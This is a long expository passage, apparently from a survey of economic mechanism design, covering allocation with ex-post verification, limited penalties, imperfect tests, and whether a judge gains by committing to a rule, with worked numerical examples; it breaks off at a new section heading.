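The favored-agent mechanism works because the judge checks a winner before handing over the prize, so a liar gets nothing. Often the judge can learn the truth only after the award. For example, a firm may need months to find out how good a new employee is. It can then fire him, but it can't take back the salary he has earned. If liars keep part of the prize, the judge can rely less on what people claim.

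### When a liar keeps part of the prize

In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (2017), Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk study a judge who gives one prize to one of several claimants, whose values are independent and equally uncertain. The judge then learns the winner's true value for free. If the winner lied, the judge can destroy a share *c* of what the prize is worth to the winner, but gains nothing by doing so. An aid agency, for example, can bar a dishonest contractor from future work. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk mention a vendor who made about $106,000 by tampering with more than 55,000 food baskets meant for Syria and was then debarred.

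The judge can't just give the prize to whoever claims the highest value. A claimant with a very low value would almost certainly lose if he were honest. If he claims the maximum, he has a good chance of winning, and he keeps a share 1 − *c* of the prize even after the judge finds out. So he lies as long as the penalty leaves him something. Once the weakest claimants lie, those with slightly higher values can't win honestly either, so they lie too. This continues until everybody claims the maximum and the judge is choosing at random.

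To keep people honest, the judge has to give the weakest claimants a reasonable chance:

chance of the weakest ≥ (1 − *c*) × chance of the strongest.

If a liar loses only 10 percent of the prize, the weakest claimants must win at least 90 percent as often as the strongest, so the judge has to treat all claims nearly alike.

Even applicants who would do harm must win at least 1 − *c* times as often as those who would do good, where *c* is the share of the prize a liar loses. Suppose half of all applicants would do good worth 2 and half would do harm worth 3. The judge then gains from awarding the prize only if 2 is more than 3(1 − *c*), so the judge should not award it unless a liar loses more than a third of it.

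### Shortlists and restricted claims

Suppose there are three claimants, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a liar loses three quarters of the prize. The best rule is a shortlist:

1. Everyone who claims a value above 2/3 goes on the list.
2. Everyone else goes on it with a probability of about 7 percent.
3. The judge draws the winner at random from the list, or from all three claimants if the list is empty.

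Strong claimants win 2/3 of the time under this rule, and weak ones 1/6 of the time. A weak claimant who pretended to be strong would also win 2/3 of the time, but he would keep only a quarter of the prize. He would average 1/6 of the prize, so he gains nothing by lying. Without the 7 percent, an honest weak claimant would win about 15 percent of the time, and lying would get him about 18 percent of the prize on average.

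The judge's average payoff is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a random draw and 3/4 if he could see all the values. His average payoff equals the bar for the shortlist because lowering the bar slightly would shift some chance of winning from the average winner to people just below it. That is worthwhile only if those people are better than the average winner.

More claimants would not help the judge. With a hundred, he would still get 2/3, while a judge who saw all the values would get 0.99. Each weak claimant's chance of winning shrinks as the number of claimants grows, so the judge has to reduce each strong claimant's chance in proportion.

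With two claimants, the judge should accept only claims between 4/9 and 7/9, give the prize to whoever makes the higher claim, and toss a coin if the claims are equal. People with values outside this range then claim the nearest value inside it. A claimant with a value above 7/9 wins 8/9 of the time and one with a value below 4/9 wins 2/9 of the time, so again the weakest win a quarter as often as the strongest. The judge gets 0.650 on average, close to the 0.667 he would get if he could see both values.

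Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk proved that these two forms cover all cases: a restricted range when there are few claimants, and a shortlist when there are many. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the bar for the shortlist is 1/(1 + √(1 − *c*)), which gives these results:

| Share of the prize a liar loses | Bar for the shortlist, and the judge's payoff | Claimants needed for a shortlist to be best |
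|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.513 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.586 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.760 | 6 |
| 99% | 0.909 | 26 |

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk see similar rules in practice. A funding agency may sort applications into a few broad categories and draw lots within each. Job forums contain many stories about personnel departments that throw away every fifth application. These stories are weak evidence for the theory, since a department with too many applications may only want to save time.

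### Paying for checks as well

Li (2020), in *Mechanism design with costly verification and limited punishment*, combined costly checks with limited penalties. The judge pays *k* to check the winner, and a liar who is caught loses only a share *c* of the prize. The model reduces to the favored-agent problem when *c* is 1 and to Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's problem when *k* is 0.

Let *φ* be the weakest claimant's chance of winning, *P* the chance that goes with a higher claim, and *Q* the probability that the judge checks a winner who made that claim. A liar expects *P*(1 − *cQ*), so the judge has to set *Q* to at least

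(1 − *φ*/*P*)/*c*.

Halving the penalty therefore doubles the number of checks he needs, and the relevant cost for him is the effective cost *k*/*c*. Since *Q* can't exceed 1, *P* can't exceed *φ*/(1 − *c*), which is Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's condition again.

A limit on the penalty also makes it harder for the judge to have a favorite. When Clara was the favorite for the grant, David never won with a low value. If he could keep any part of the grant after being caught, he would have nothing to lose by lying, so the judge has to give him some chance of winning when he admits his value is low. With a full penalty, the judge loses nothing by tossing a coin instead of favoring Clara when both claims are low. Li shows that as the penalty shrinks, the judge at first has less room to treat equally promising claimants differently.

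Solving Li's equations for Clara and David, with a check that costs 0.08, gives the best rule that treats them equally:

| Share of the prize a caught liar loses | Claims that count as equally low | Claims that count as equally high | Judge's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | below 0.40 | none | 0.608 |
| 80% | below 0.45 | none | 0.596 |
| 70% | below 0.55 | above 0.85 | 0.587 |
| 50% | below 0.70 | above 0.70 | 0.544 |
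| 20% | below 0.90 | above 0.90 | 0.501 |

If both claims are low, the judge draws the winner at random and checks nobody. Otherwise, in the first three rows, the higher claim wins, unless both are in the high group, in which case he tosses a coin. He always checks a winner from the high group and sometimes checks one from between the two groups. In the last two rows nothing lies between the groups, so the best rule is a shortlist. Anyone with a high claim goes on it, and anyone with a low claim goes on it with a probability of about 23 percent if a liar loses half the prize, or 76 percent if he loses a fifth. The judge draws the winner from the list and checks him only if his claim was high. If a liar loses less than 16 percent of the prize, checks aren't worth their cost, and the judge should draw lots.

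The high group first appears when the penalty falls below about 77 percent. As the penalty falls further, the group grows and then shrinks. A smaller penalty makes lies harder to deter, so the judge has to limit how often the strongest claimants win. But it also makes checking more expensive, so he puts more people in the low group to save on checks. Those people then win more often and have less reason to lie, so he can reward the very strongest claimants again. Li found the same pattern in an example with eight claimants. If checks are free, only the first effect exists, and the high group keeps growing as the penalty falls.

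The best rule also depends on the number of claimants. With a penalty of 80 percent, the judge needs no high group when there are two claimants. With three, he needs a high group and a range in between where the higher claim wins. With four or more, he should use a shortlist with a bar of about 0.74.

Li also found that the earlier advice to favor claimants whose value is less uncertain holds when there are only a few claimants, but that when there are many, the judge should favor the group whose values are more uncertain. Under a shortlist, members of a favored group are more likely to win whether their values are high or low, and a more uncertain group contains more people with very high values.

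### Tests that a liar may pass

A limited penalty has the same effect as a check that sometimes fails. If the judge catches only three lies in four but can then take back the whole prize, a liar loses three quarters of the prize on average, as in the example with three claimants. This equivalence covers checks that miss lies at a fixed rate. Other checks catch some liars more easily than others, and the judge may have several checks to choose from.

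In *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2025) studied a judge who hears a claim and then gives the speaker one pass-or-fail test. The speaker's type determines how likely he is to pass if he tries. Anybody can fail on purpose, for instance by leaving a question blank.

Suppose a real expert passes test A 90 percent of the time and test B 60 percent of the time, while an impostor passes them 30 and 40 percent of the time. The judge never needs test B, because he can give test A and accept only two in three passes, chosen at random. The expert then passes 60 percent of the time, as on test B, but the impostor passes only 20 percent of the time. Ball and Kattwinkel call A *more discerning* than B for the expert. If every type has a most discerning test, the judge can always give a speaker the one for the type he claims to be.

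Such a test doesn't always exist. In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 model, each of the two checks exposes a different impostor, so neither can replace the other.

Choosing the test separately from the claim also means that the applicants who had to exaggerate their experience by a year can tell the truth. The employer wanted people with at least two years, but applicants with one year could pass the test for two, though not the test for three, so people with two years had to claim three. He can instead ask for the truth and give anyone who says "two years" the test for three, which only those who really have two years will pass.

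Suppose honest people always pass their own test. Then each type's own test is the most discerning one for that type if and only if, for any types A, B and C, the chance that A passes for C is at least the chance that A passes for B multiplied by the chance that B passes for C. For example, if people with one year of experience pass for two half the time, and people with two years pass for three half the time, then people with one year must pass for three at least a quarter of the time. When every chance is either 0 or 1, this is Green and Laffont's nested range condition.

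When payments are possible, even a weak test can be valuable. Suppose a program is worth $10 to students and $20 to non-students, and there are equal numbers of each. Without a test, the seller earns $10 per potential buyer, either by charging everyone $10 or by selling only to non-students at $20. Suppose instead that a test of student status passes one in five false claims, and a buyer who fails leaves without the program. A false claim is then worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 to a non-student, so the seller can charge students $10 and non-students $18, and earns $14 on average. A perfect test would bring in $15. Ball and Kattwinkel show in a more general model that the best pricing rule changes gradually as the test improves, from the rule for a seller with no test to one that charges buyers their full value.

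The seller could reach $15 with the weak test if he could also fine those who fail it. A fine of $2.50 would be enough, because non-students fail four times out of five. Ball and Kattwinkel cite *Mechanism Design*, by Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, for the general point that imperfect checks work almost as well as perfect ones if punishments can be arbitrarily severe. Their own model rules out such punishments by letting buyers walk away at any time.

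### When a self-appraisal helps

A judge may also have free but unreliable information, such as a worker's sales record. Many firms also ask workers to assess themselves, and critics object that workers will exaggerate. Silva (2024), in *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, worked out when the critics are right. In his model, a firm decides whether to promote a worker who wants promotion whatever his ability. The worker knows more about his ability than the firm does, but he assesses himself without knowing what the firm's record shows.

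If ability has a single dimension and better workers tend to sell more, the firm gains nothing by asking a worker about his ability. His answer could matter only if it changed how the firm used his sales record, for example if the firm promoted some workers for high sales and others for middling sales. But every good worker stands out from every bad one by selling more, so an option that rewards middling sales appeals more to bad workers than to good ones.

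The answer changes if workers can be good in different ways. Suppose 20 percent of workers have only technical skill, 20 percent have only social skill, and 60 percent have neither. The firm wants to promote anyone with a skill, and its assessment of each skill is right 80 percent of the time. If it asks the workers nothing, its best rule is to promote everyone with at least one good assessment. It then rejects 16 percent of the deserving workers and promotes 36 percent of the others, so 28 percent of its decisions are wrong.

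Suppose the firm asks workers which skill they want it to consider, and promotes them if its assessment of that skill is good. Skilled workers name a skill they have and get promoted 80 percent of the time. Workers with neither skill get promoted 20 percent of the time, whichever they name. The firm's error rate falls from 28 to 20 percent. Silva proposes similar "evaluation tracks" for workers with different strengths, and notes that the firm doesn't have to commit to them.

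Talk can help the judge even when quality has only one dimension. Silva shows that talk is useless if the judge can rank his possible signals so that the higher the signal, the more likely it is to come from any deserving type relative to any undeserving one. A faulty check may not allow such a ranking. Suppose a product has one of four grades, two good and two bad. A quarter of products are good, and the grades within each pair are equally common. An inspector reports the right grade 70 percent of the time and each wrong grade 10 percent of the time. A buyer who buys whenever the inspector reports a good grade errs 20 percent of the time. If he first asks the seller for the grade, and buys only if the seller names a good one and the inspector reports the same grade, he errs 15 percent of the time. Asking helps because a seller with a bad product has to guess which good grade the inspector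 might report by mistake.

In another of Silva's examples, an author knows which of an editor's referees is competent. Under some conditions, the editor does best to let the author name a referee and then follow that referee's advice.

The result that talk is useless depends on the ruling being yes or no, or on both sides caring only about averages. Silva cites other work showing that, with the same kind of signal, talk can help if the judge has more than two options and at least one side dislikes risk. He doesn't test this on real self-appraisals, and workers may not know their own strengths as well as the model assumes.

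### What the judge can reveal

A judge with free information may also be able to pay for a reliable check. In *Costless Information and Costly Verification*, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2023) found that under fairly general conditions he gains nothing by keeping his information secret from the speaker, even though a liar who doesn't know the evidence against him can't tell how risky his lie is.

They illustrate this with a court that sees some pretrial evidence and can hold a costly trial, which always reveals the truth. Of every six defendants, three are guilty. The evidence points to guilt for two of the guilty and one of the innocent. Suppose the judge intends to acquit all the innocent and half of the guilty. If defendants know the evidence, he has to try half of those who plead not guilty, or the guilty would plead not guilty too. This comes to 1.5 trials per six defendants.

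If the evidence is secret, the judge can limit trials to three quarters of the defendants who plead not guilty and have evidence pointing to their guilt. A guilty defendant expects a two in three chance of such evidence, so he still faces an even chance of a trial if he lies. But only one in three innocent defendants faces such evidence, so the judge holds just 0.75 trials per six defendants.

The judge can save as much without secrecy by changing which guilty defendants he acquits. When the evidence points to innocence, he acquits everyone. When it points to guilt, he acquits a quarter of those who plead guilty and tries three quarters of those who plead not guilty. He still acquits half of the guilty overall, and a guilty defendant who knows the evidence gains nothing by lying. This works because the judge cares how often he acquits guilty people, but not what the evidence was when he did.

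Kattwinkel and Knoepfle proved that the best rule has a simple form for any number of types and signals, as long as stronger signals point to higher types. If the judge's information is favorable enough, he grants the request without asking anything. Otherwise he refuses it unless the speaker appeals. He checks every appeal and grants it if the true value is high enough to justify the cost of the check. The speaker would behave the same way if he knew the judge's information.

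The result still holds if favorable information also makes granting the request directly more valuable. If the information makes granting the request less valuable, the result fails and secrecy helps. This can happen if the judge privately knows what a prize costs him and more expensive prizes tend to be worth more to the recipient. Secrecy would also help if the judge could use payments, because he could offer the speaker bets on the secret information that only an honest speaker would want to take.

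Modern criminal procedure generally favors openness. Kattwinkel and Knoepfle note that Austria's code of 1803 required the court to tell a defendant only enough for him to know that he was accused, while today's code gives him the right to learn all the charges.

A firm that uses self-appraisals needs more secrecy, because it has no reliable check and relies on workers not knowing their results. If workers in the two-skill example saw their assessments before choosing which skill to name, anyone with a good assessment would name that skill. The firm would again promote everyone with at least one good assessment, and its error rate would return to 28 percent.

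## Whether a judge gains by committing to a rule, 2004 to the present

The firm in Silva's two-skill example can follow its promotion rule without committing to it in advance. Other judges may be tempted to abandon a rule after hearing the speaker, and if speakers expect this, the rule no longer serves its purpose. Since 2004, economists have found large classes of problems in which the judge is never tempted to abandon the rule, and others in which he is.

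In the television producer's problem, hawks and doves each make up 20 percent of the candidates, and pretenders make up 30 percent. The producer errs 40 percent of the time if he reads statements naively, and 30 percent if he commits to inviting anyone who argues a side.

Suppose he can change his mind after hearing the hawk's case. If he expects every pretender to argue that side, he puts the odds at 30 to 20 that he is facing a pretender, so he breaks the rule. If he expects half of the pretenders to argue each side, the odds are 20 to 15 that he is facing a real hawk, a probability of 4/7, and he is happy to send the invitation.

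The pretenders don't have to split exactly evenly, although Glazer and Rubinstein call the even split a knife-edge condition. The producer is willing to keep to the rule as long as each side attracts between a third and two thirds of the pretenders, because the pretenders on each side then don't outnumber the real hawks or real doves. Pretenders get an invitation whichever side they argue, so they are willing to split in these proportions but have no incentive to do so.

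A rule is credible if it is part of a *sequential equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, speakers do as well as they can given the rule, and every ruling is the judge's best choice given what he believes. His beliefs must fit the speakers' behavior, but after a statement he expected nobody to make, he may believe almost anything.

Although the best rule is credible, worse outcomes are also possible. In another equilibrium, all candidates keep quiet, the producer invites nobody, and the error rate is 40 percent. If someone did speak, the producer would take him for a pretender, so a real hawk gains nothing by speaking. A producer who can publish his rule avoids this outcome, so commitment may still be useful to him.

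### Travelers and bridges

Glazer and Rubinstein proved that the best rule is credible in every problem of this kind with finitely many types. They compared statements to bridges over a river. Each type of traveler can use only some of the bridges. A guard can't tell welcome travelers from unwelcome ones, so he can only open or close each bridge. He wants to maximize the number of welcome travelers who cross minus the number of unwelcome ones who do.

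The guard has no reason to close an open bridge if at least half of the travelers on it are welcome. Suppose he has opened the best set of bridges, but most of the travelers on one of them are unwelcome. Some of the unwelcome travelers may be able to switch to another open bridge where most travelers are welcome, and they lose nothing by doing so. They can also move in a chain, some from the first bridge to a second and others from the second to a third to make room for them.

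If enough of them can move, the problem disappears. If not, the crowded bridge and all the bridges to which its surplus could spread form a group on which most travelers are unwelcome, and the unwelcome ones can't cross anywhere else. The guard would do better to close the whole group, so the set of bridges he opened can't have been the best. By a similar argument, he has no reason to open a closed bridge.

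In the producer's problem, the hawk's case and the dove's case correspond to two open bridges. Each bridge carries 20 welcome travelers, and 30 unwelcome travelers can use either one. If all 30 use the same bridge, between 10 and 20 of them have to switch so that neither bridge carries more unwelcome travelers than welcome ones.

### Tossing a coin without having promised to

When the judge chooses what to check, his best rule may require a coin toss, and he has to be willing to follow the result. In the 2004 model, Glazer and Rubinstein obtained the speakers' side of the equilibrium from the *dual* of their linear program, a second problem whose solution has the same value. The dual gives each L a weight and maximizes the total weight, subject to the constraint that the weights of the L's containing a given type add up to no more than that type's share of all speakers.

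These weights determine how often people lie. Deserving speakers tell the truth. For each of his L's, an undeserving speaker pretends to be its deserving type with a probability equal to that L's weight divided by his own share. Otherwise, he admits that his request is unjustified.

In the example with two witnesses, each testimony has three possible values and all nine combinations are equally likely. The solution gives a weight of 1/18 to each of three L's. If both witnesses said 1, the lawyer claims with equal probability that they said 1 and 2 or that they said 1 and 3. If both said 2, he claims with equal probability that they said 1 and 2 or that they said 2 and 3.

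A judge who hears "1 and 2" therefore believes it with probability 1/2. The other possibilities are that both witnesses said 1 or both said 2, each with probability 1/4. If he investigates the first witness and confirms the 1, only (1, 2) and (1, 1) remain, and the odds are two to one that the testimonies differ, so he should release the suspect. Investigating the second witness leads to the same odds, so he is willing to choose which witness to investigate by tossing a coin.

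After hearing the claim, the judge does equally well whether he tosses a coin to decide which witness to investigate or always investigates the first. But if lawyers expected him to always investigate the first, they would lie only about the second. The equilibrium therefore requires him to keep choosing at random, although he has no particular reason to do so.

Sometimes the best rule is credible only if some people lie with no hope of success. For example, the employer who wants applicants who did well in both jobs always checks the second, because 30 percent of applicants did well only in the first job and 10 percent only in the second. Applicants who did well only in the first job gain nothing by lying. But if they all told the truth, the only false claims he had to worry about would come from the other group, and he would rather check the first job. He keeps checking the second only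 if at least a third of the applicants who did well only in the first lie anyway.

Glazer and Rubinstein did not consider credibility a crucial test of a rule, because a judge may stick to a rule to protect his reputation, and because the freedom to choose beliefs after unexpected statements makes the test fairly easy to pass. They were still surprised that the solution to the dual problem was a strategy for the speaker.

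The judge in the two-witness problem gains a lot from randomizing, and he doesn't need commitment to do it. In other problems, the gains from commitment and from randomizing often go together. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) studies a speaker, rather than a judge, who can commit in advance to how he will disclose information. When there are finitely many states and actions, this speaker gains from commitment if and only if he gains from randomizing, apart from exceptional cases.

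The optimal rule for the debate between Anna and Ben is credible too. In the equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, Anna opens with the first aspect to which Ben has no winning reply. If there is no such aspect, she opens with the first one in her favor. Ben gives his first winning reply or, if he has none, the first aspect in his favor. Suppose Anna shows 1 and Ben answers with 2, which wins under the rule. The judge can infer that Ben had a winning reply to every opening available to Anna. Ben must therefore have at least one of aspects 3 and 4, and at least one of 4 and 5. Five states fit, and Anna has the majority only in ABABA, so ruling for Ben is right four times out of five.

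As in the producer's problem, there is a worse equilibrium, in which the judge counts every skipped aspect for the other side and makes seven errors instead of three. He is still responding as well as he can to how the debaters behave under that rule. If he could announce the optimal table in advance, he would avoid the four extra errors.

### A third option

These results concern a judge who can only say yes or no. Glazer and Rubinstein pointed out in 2006 that a third ruling can make commitment valuable. In a concrete version of their example, a manager can pay each worker a large bonus, a small one or none. Forty percent of workers deserve the large bonus. The other 60 percent deserve the small one because they made a mistake, and each has the only record of it. The manager gains 1 by paying the deserved bonus, loses 1 by paying the wrong one, and gets 0 by paying none.

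His best fixed rule is to pay the small bonus to workers who show a record of their mistake and nothing to the rest, which gets him 0.6 on average. But he then knows that a worker who shows nothing deserves the large bonus, so he wants to pay it. If workers expect him to do so, those who made mistakes hide them. He then does best to pay everyone the small bonus, which is right for 60 percent of them and wrong for 40 percent, so he gets only 0.2 on average.

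A committed manager could do even better by randomizing. If workers value the small bonus at exactly half of the large one, he can toss a coin to decide whether workers who show nothing get the large bonus or none. Workers with a record still have no reason to hide it, and he gets 0.8 on average.

Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, showed that neither commitment nor chance helps the judge if his payoff is a concave function of the speaker's. This means that, for every type of speaker, the judge likes a middling reward at least as much as any gamble between a higher and a lower one that the speaker values equally. The manager's payoffs don't meet this condition. If a worker deserves the large bonus, the manager loses 1 by paying the small one but gains 1/2 on average by tossing a coin between the large bonus and none. With only two rulings there is no middling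 reward, so the condition always holds.

### A professor's salary

A judge setting a salary, a price or damages can choose among many values and usually wants to get as close as he can to the right one. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2015; final version 2017) showed that, under fairly natural conditions, such a judge gains nothing by committing to a rule.

In their main example, a professor negotiates his salary with a dean. Half of all professors have no evidence of what they are worth, and their average value is 60. A quarter have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The remaining quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejected paper, and are worth 30. Professors can hide evidence but can't forge it. The dean wants to minimize the squared difference between salary and value.

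Suppose the dean has not committed to a rule. Professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it, so two thirds of the professors who show nothing are worth 60 and one third are worth 30. The dean pays them the average, 50. His average squared error is 150.

A dean who could commit might try to reward professors for admitting a rejection. He would have to pay them at least as much as professors with no evidence, who are worth more, or they would hide the rejection. If he paid 55 for a rejection and 45 for no evidence, he would learn everybody's value, but his average squared error would rise to about 269. He can't do better than paying 90 for good evidence and 50 to everyone else, so the best policy with commitment is the same as the outcome without it.

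Hart and colleagues proved this for any problem that meets three conditions:

- A type is a set of pieces of evidence. The speaker can show all of it, or any part of it that could be somebody else's whole evidence.
- Every type wants the highest reward he can get.
- For each type, and for any group of types that the judge can't tell apart, there is one best reward, and the judge does worse the further he moves from it.

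The first condition implies Green and Laffont's nested range condition, so the judge can limit himself to policies under which people reveal everything. A person with more evidence isn't necessarily worth more. For example, a professor with a rejection has more evidence than one with nothing, but is worth less.

Suppose that in equilibrium one type hides evidence to pass for another. The type who hides evidence must be worth less than the type he imitates, because nobody wants to pass for someone worth less than himself. The judge can separate the two only by giving the type with more evidence a higher reward, which moves both rewards away from what each type is worth. Separating types helps the judge only when the type with more evidence is worth more, and in that case people reveal their evidence even if the judge hasn't committed to a rule.

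### A slight preference for the truth

These conditions don't rule out bad equilibria. Suppose the quarter of professors who can show good evidence consists of two groups. Those with only an acceptance make up 20 percent of all professors and are worth 102 each. Those with both an acceptance and a rejection make up 5 percent and are worth 42 each. In the sensible equilibrium, both groups show only the acceptance and get 90, their average value, and everyone else gets 50.

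But in another equilibrium, nobody shows anything and everyone gets 60. If a professor showed an acceptance, the dean would suspect he was hiding a rejection and pay him no more than 60. Hart and colleagues note that this equilibrium passes all the standard tests game theorists use to rule out unreasonable beliefs.

To exclude it, they assume that people lean slightly toward the truth. A speaker who would get the same reward either way reveals everything, and every speaker has a tiny chance of revealing everything, perhaps by a slip. If nobody normally shows an acceptance, the dean should take a lone acceptance to be the professor's whole evidence. He therefore offers 102, professors with only an acceptance show it, and the bad equilibrium no longer holds. Under this assumption, the only equilibrium outcome is the same as the best outcome with commitment.

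Glazer and Rubinstein showed that the judge's best rule is one possible outcome without commitment. Hart and colleagues proved the stronger result that it is the only one, so the judge gains nothing by announcing it. Their result applies to a narrower kind of evidence, because it requires that a speaker be able to show everything he has. This excludes the pretender, who can argue for either side but not both.

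In equilibrium, people who reveal everything get at most what they are worth, and people who hide something get more. The average salary equals the average value because the dean pays silent professors their average value. In the first example, professors without evidence are worth 60 but get 50, and this shortfall funds the extra 20 that goes to each colleague hiding a rejection.

Hart and colleagues apply the result to financial markets, where firms may not lie but can often withhold bad news. No single buyer sets the price of a share, so nobody could commit to a pricing rule. According to the theorem, a planner who could impose one would not separate good firms from bad ones any better than the market does. Hart and colleagues also show that each of the theorem's conditions is necessary. The manager with two bonuses violates the condition of a single best reward, because when a worker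 deserves the large bonus, the manager would rather pay the large one or none than the small one in between.

### What to infer from silence

Courts in the United States interpret the Fifth Amendment to mean that neither judge nor jury may hold a defendant's refusal to provide information against him. English law is less protective. Under a 1994 act, suspects are warned that their defense may be harmed if they fail to mention during questioning something they later rely on in court. Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be allowed to draw adverse inferences. In their model, a judge who hasn't committed to a rule draws such inferences, and no policy could produce better rulings than his, so a court can't do better by promising to ignore silence.

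In the salary example, a dean who promised not to hold silence against anyone would pay 60 to everyone who showed nothing, and his average squared error would rise from 150 to 225. But professors with no evidence would get what they are worth instead of 10 less. These professors correspond to innocent people in a criminal court who can't prove their innocence. Many people would accept a less accurate court to protect them.

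The theorem can accommodate this objection, because it allows the judge to dislike one kind of error more than the other. If the dean thought underpaying by a given amount was ten times as bad as overpaying by the same amount, he would pay about 58.6 to someone who showed nothing. He would still draw an inference from silence, but it would hardly affect the salary. So the theorem is an argument against banning the inference altogether, but it gives little guidance on how strong the inference should be.

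A more basic objection is that the model assumes people stay silent only because they have nothing to show or are hiding something bad. Real suspects may also keep quiet because they are frightened or want to protect a relative, even if they could clear themselves. A court that underestimated how common this is would infer too much from silence. The model also leaves out the police, who may put more pressure on suspects if silence counts as evidence.

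### Several speakers

In 2019, Ben-Porath and colleagues extended the result to judges who face several speakers. For example, a dean has one new post to assign, and every department wants it. Each department knows how valuable the post would be there and may have evidence of that value. The values are independent, and no money changes hands.

Without commitment, the dean looks at the evidence and then gives the post to the department that seems most valuable. Each department therefore wants the dean's estimate of its value to be as high as possible, whatever the others do. This is the same problem faced by the professor who wants a high salary, so the dean can work out separately what each department will reveal and then compare the estimates.

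Suppose two departments have the same chances as the professor. A department with good evidence shows it, and the dean values that department at 90. He values a department that shows no good evidence at 50. At least one department has good evidence 44 percent of the time, so the post is worth 67.5 on average. It would be worth 60 if he chose at random, and 71.25 if he knew both values. Committing to a rule can't raise the average above 67.5.

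To see why, take all the types of one department that the dean can't tell apart. He would like to give the post more often to those worth more than the group's average. They would like that too, so they would already have proved their value if they could, and a promise doesn't give them evidence they lack. He would also like to give the post less often to those worth less than the average. They may well have evidence that would identify them, but they would show it only if doing so got them the post more often.

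Randomizing doesn't help this dean either, and the outcome stays the same if departments speak in turn and hear what the others have said. The result covers problems in which some people want a thing and others want to avoid it, such as an unpopular task or a hospital that all residents have to pay for. It requires that each speaker can show all his evidence at once, and that all possible types of a speaker care about the same feature of the outcome, although they may disagree about whether more of it is better.

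### Where a promise pays

In these problems the judge never has to act in a way he regrets after hearing the speaker. He learns what he can from the evidence and responds to it. Committing to a rule helps him when people are honest only because he has promised to do something he has no reason to do once they have been honest.

Commitment can help the judge when speakers don't all want the same thing. In another example by Hart and colleagues, half of the professors have no evidence and are worth 60. The other half have bad evidence and are worth 30, but want a salary as close as possible to 50, because a higher one brings duties they dislike. Without commitment, the dean would pay professors who show bad evidence only 30, so they hide it. Everyone gets 45, and the squared error is 225.

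Suppose the dean commits to paying 30 for bad evidence and 70 for none. Both salaries are 20 away from 50, so professors with bad evidence lose nothing by showing it. The average squared error falls to 50. The dean can halve it to 25 by paying 35 and 65 instead. But once a professor has shown no evidence, the dean knows that the professor is worth 60 and would rather pay 60. If professors expect this, those with bad evidence hide it again, because 60 is closer to 50 than 35 is.

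A promise can also help when there is no evidence. Suppose the right budget for a division may be anything from zero to $1 million, and its head always wants $250,000 more than the right amount. Without commitment, the company learns nothing from him and grants $500,000, which is off by about $289,000 (the square root of the average squared error). If it promises to grant whatever he requests, he asks for what he wants, and the grant is always $250,000 too high. The promise is hard to keep, because each request reveals the right budget and the company would then prefer to grant $250,000 less than he asked for.

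Unreliable evidence has a similar effect. Suppose a professor knows whether he is worth 90 or 30, both equally likely, and the dean gets a reference that is right 80 percent of the time. Without commitment, the dean learns nothing from the professor's claims, since a weak professor would make the same ones as a strong professor. The dean pays 78 after a good reference and 42 after a bad one, for an average squared error of 576.

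With commitment, the dean can offer a choice between a fixed salary of 44 and one that depends on the reference, 88 if it is good and 33 if it is bad. A weak professor who cares only about his average salary expects 44 either way, so he may as well take the fixed one. A strong professor expects 77 from the second contract, so he chooses it. The average squared error falls to about 425. But the dean now knows that anyone who chose the second contract is worth 90, and he must still pay him 33 if the reference is bad.

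Errors in the evidence don't always make commitment valuable. Silva's firm does just as well without committing to a rule, although its assessments are no more reliable than this reference. It only has to decide whether to promote each worker, and even a worker who has a skill may not have the one he names, so the firm can never decide from his choice alone.

The problem is plainest when checks are costly, as in the audit game. When David claims to be worth 0.7, the favored-agent rule requires the judge to spend 0.08 confirming what he already believes. A judge who can't commit may as well ignore both claimants and check whomever he likes, which gets him about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.608 under the rule.

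Ben-Porath and colleagues found a close link between evidence and costly checks, but they stress that it concerns only how the judge's rule is calculated, so it doesn't contradict this. They considered claimants who can either prove their exact value or prove nothing, an assumption from Ronald Dye's 1985 model of accounting. The best rules for such claimants resemble the best rules for a judge who pays for checks, and in some problems the judge who pays can calculate his rule from a matching problem with evidence. A judge who is shown a document already has proof of the claimant's value, but one who hears only a claim must still be willing to pay to check it.

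A judge therefore gains little from commitment when evidence is exact and free, speakers agree on what they want, and the judge either makes a yes-or-no ruling or dislikes larger errors more. This does not hold across the whole field, because most of the rules for loans, taxes and prizes depend on promises that the judge would like to break.

### People who dislike lying

Another paper with the main title *Evidence Games*, by Osun and Ozbay, tested the equivalence in an experiment. One participant had evidence about his own performance and could disclose all, part or none of it. A second participant set the first's pay and wanted it to match his true performance. In theory, it should not have mattered whether the second participant could commit to a pay schedule beforehand.

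In the experiment, commitment did matter. With commitment, pay matched performance more closely and was higher overall. Osun and Ozbay explain this by an aversion to lying. Some people would disclose bad evidence even if doing so left them worse off, and a judge who can commit can take this into account when setting his pay schedule.

In the theory of Hart and colleagues, people prefer the truth only when their salary is the same either way. A stronger preference changes the result. Suppose the professor with a rejection would give up as much as 10 in salary to avoid hiding it. Without a commitment from the dean, he still hides it, because revealing it would lower his salary by 20. If the dean commits to paying about 43 for a rejection and 53 for no evidence, the professor reveals the rejection, and the dean's average squared error falls from 150 to about 67. The dean has to commit before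 seeing the evidence because he pays the professor with the rejection about 13 more than the professor is worth.

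## When one check is enough to learn everything, from 2019

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, showed that a judge who can check only one part of the evidence can often learn everything. For example, a dean who sets a professor's salary wants to know what the professor is worth, which may depend on research, teaching and other things. If the dean can check only one of these, he chooses which one at random, with odds that depend on what the professor claims.

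### A payoff that depends on what the judge believes

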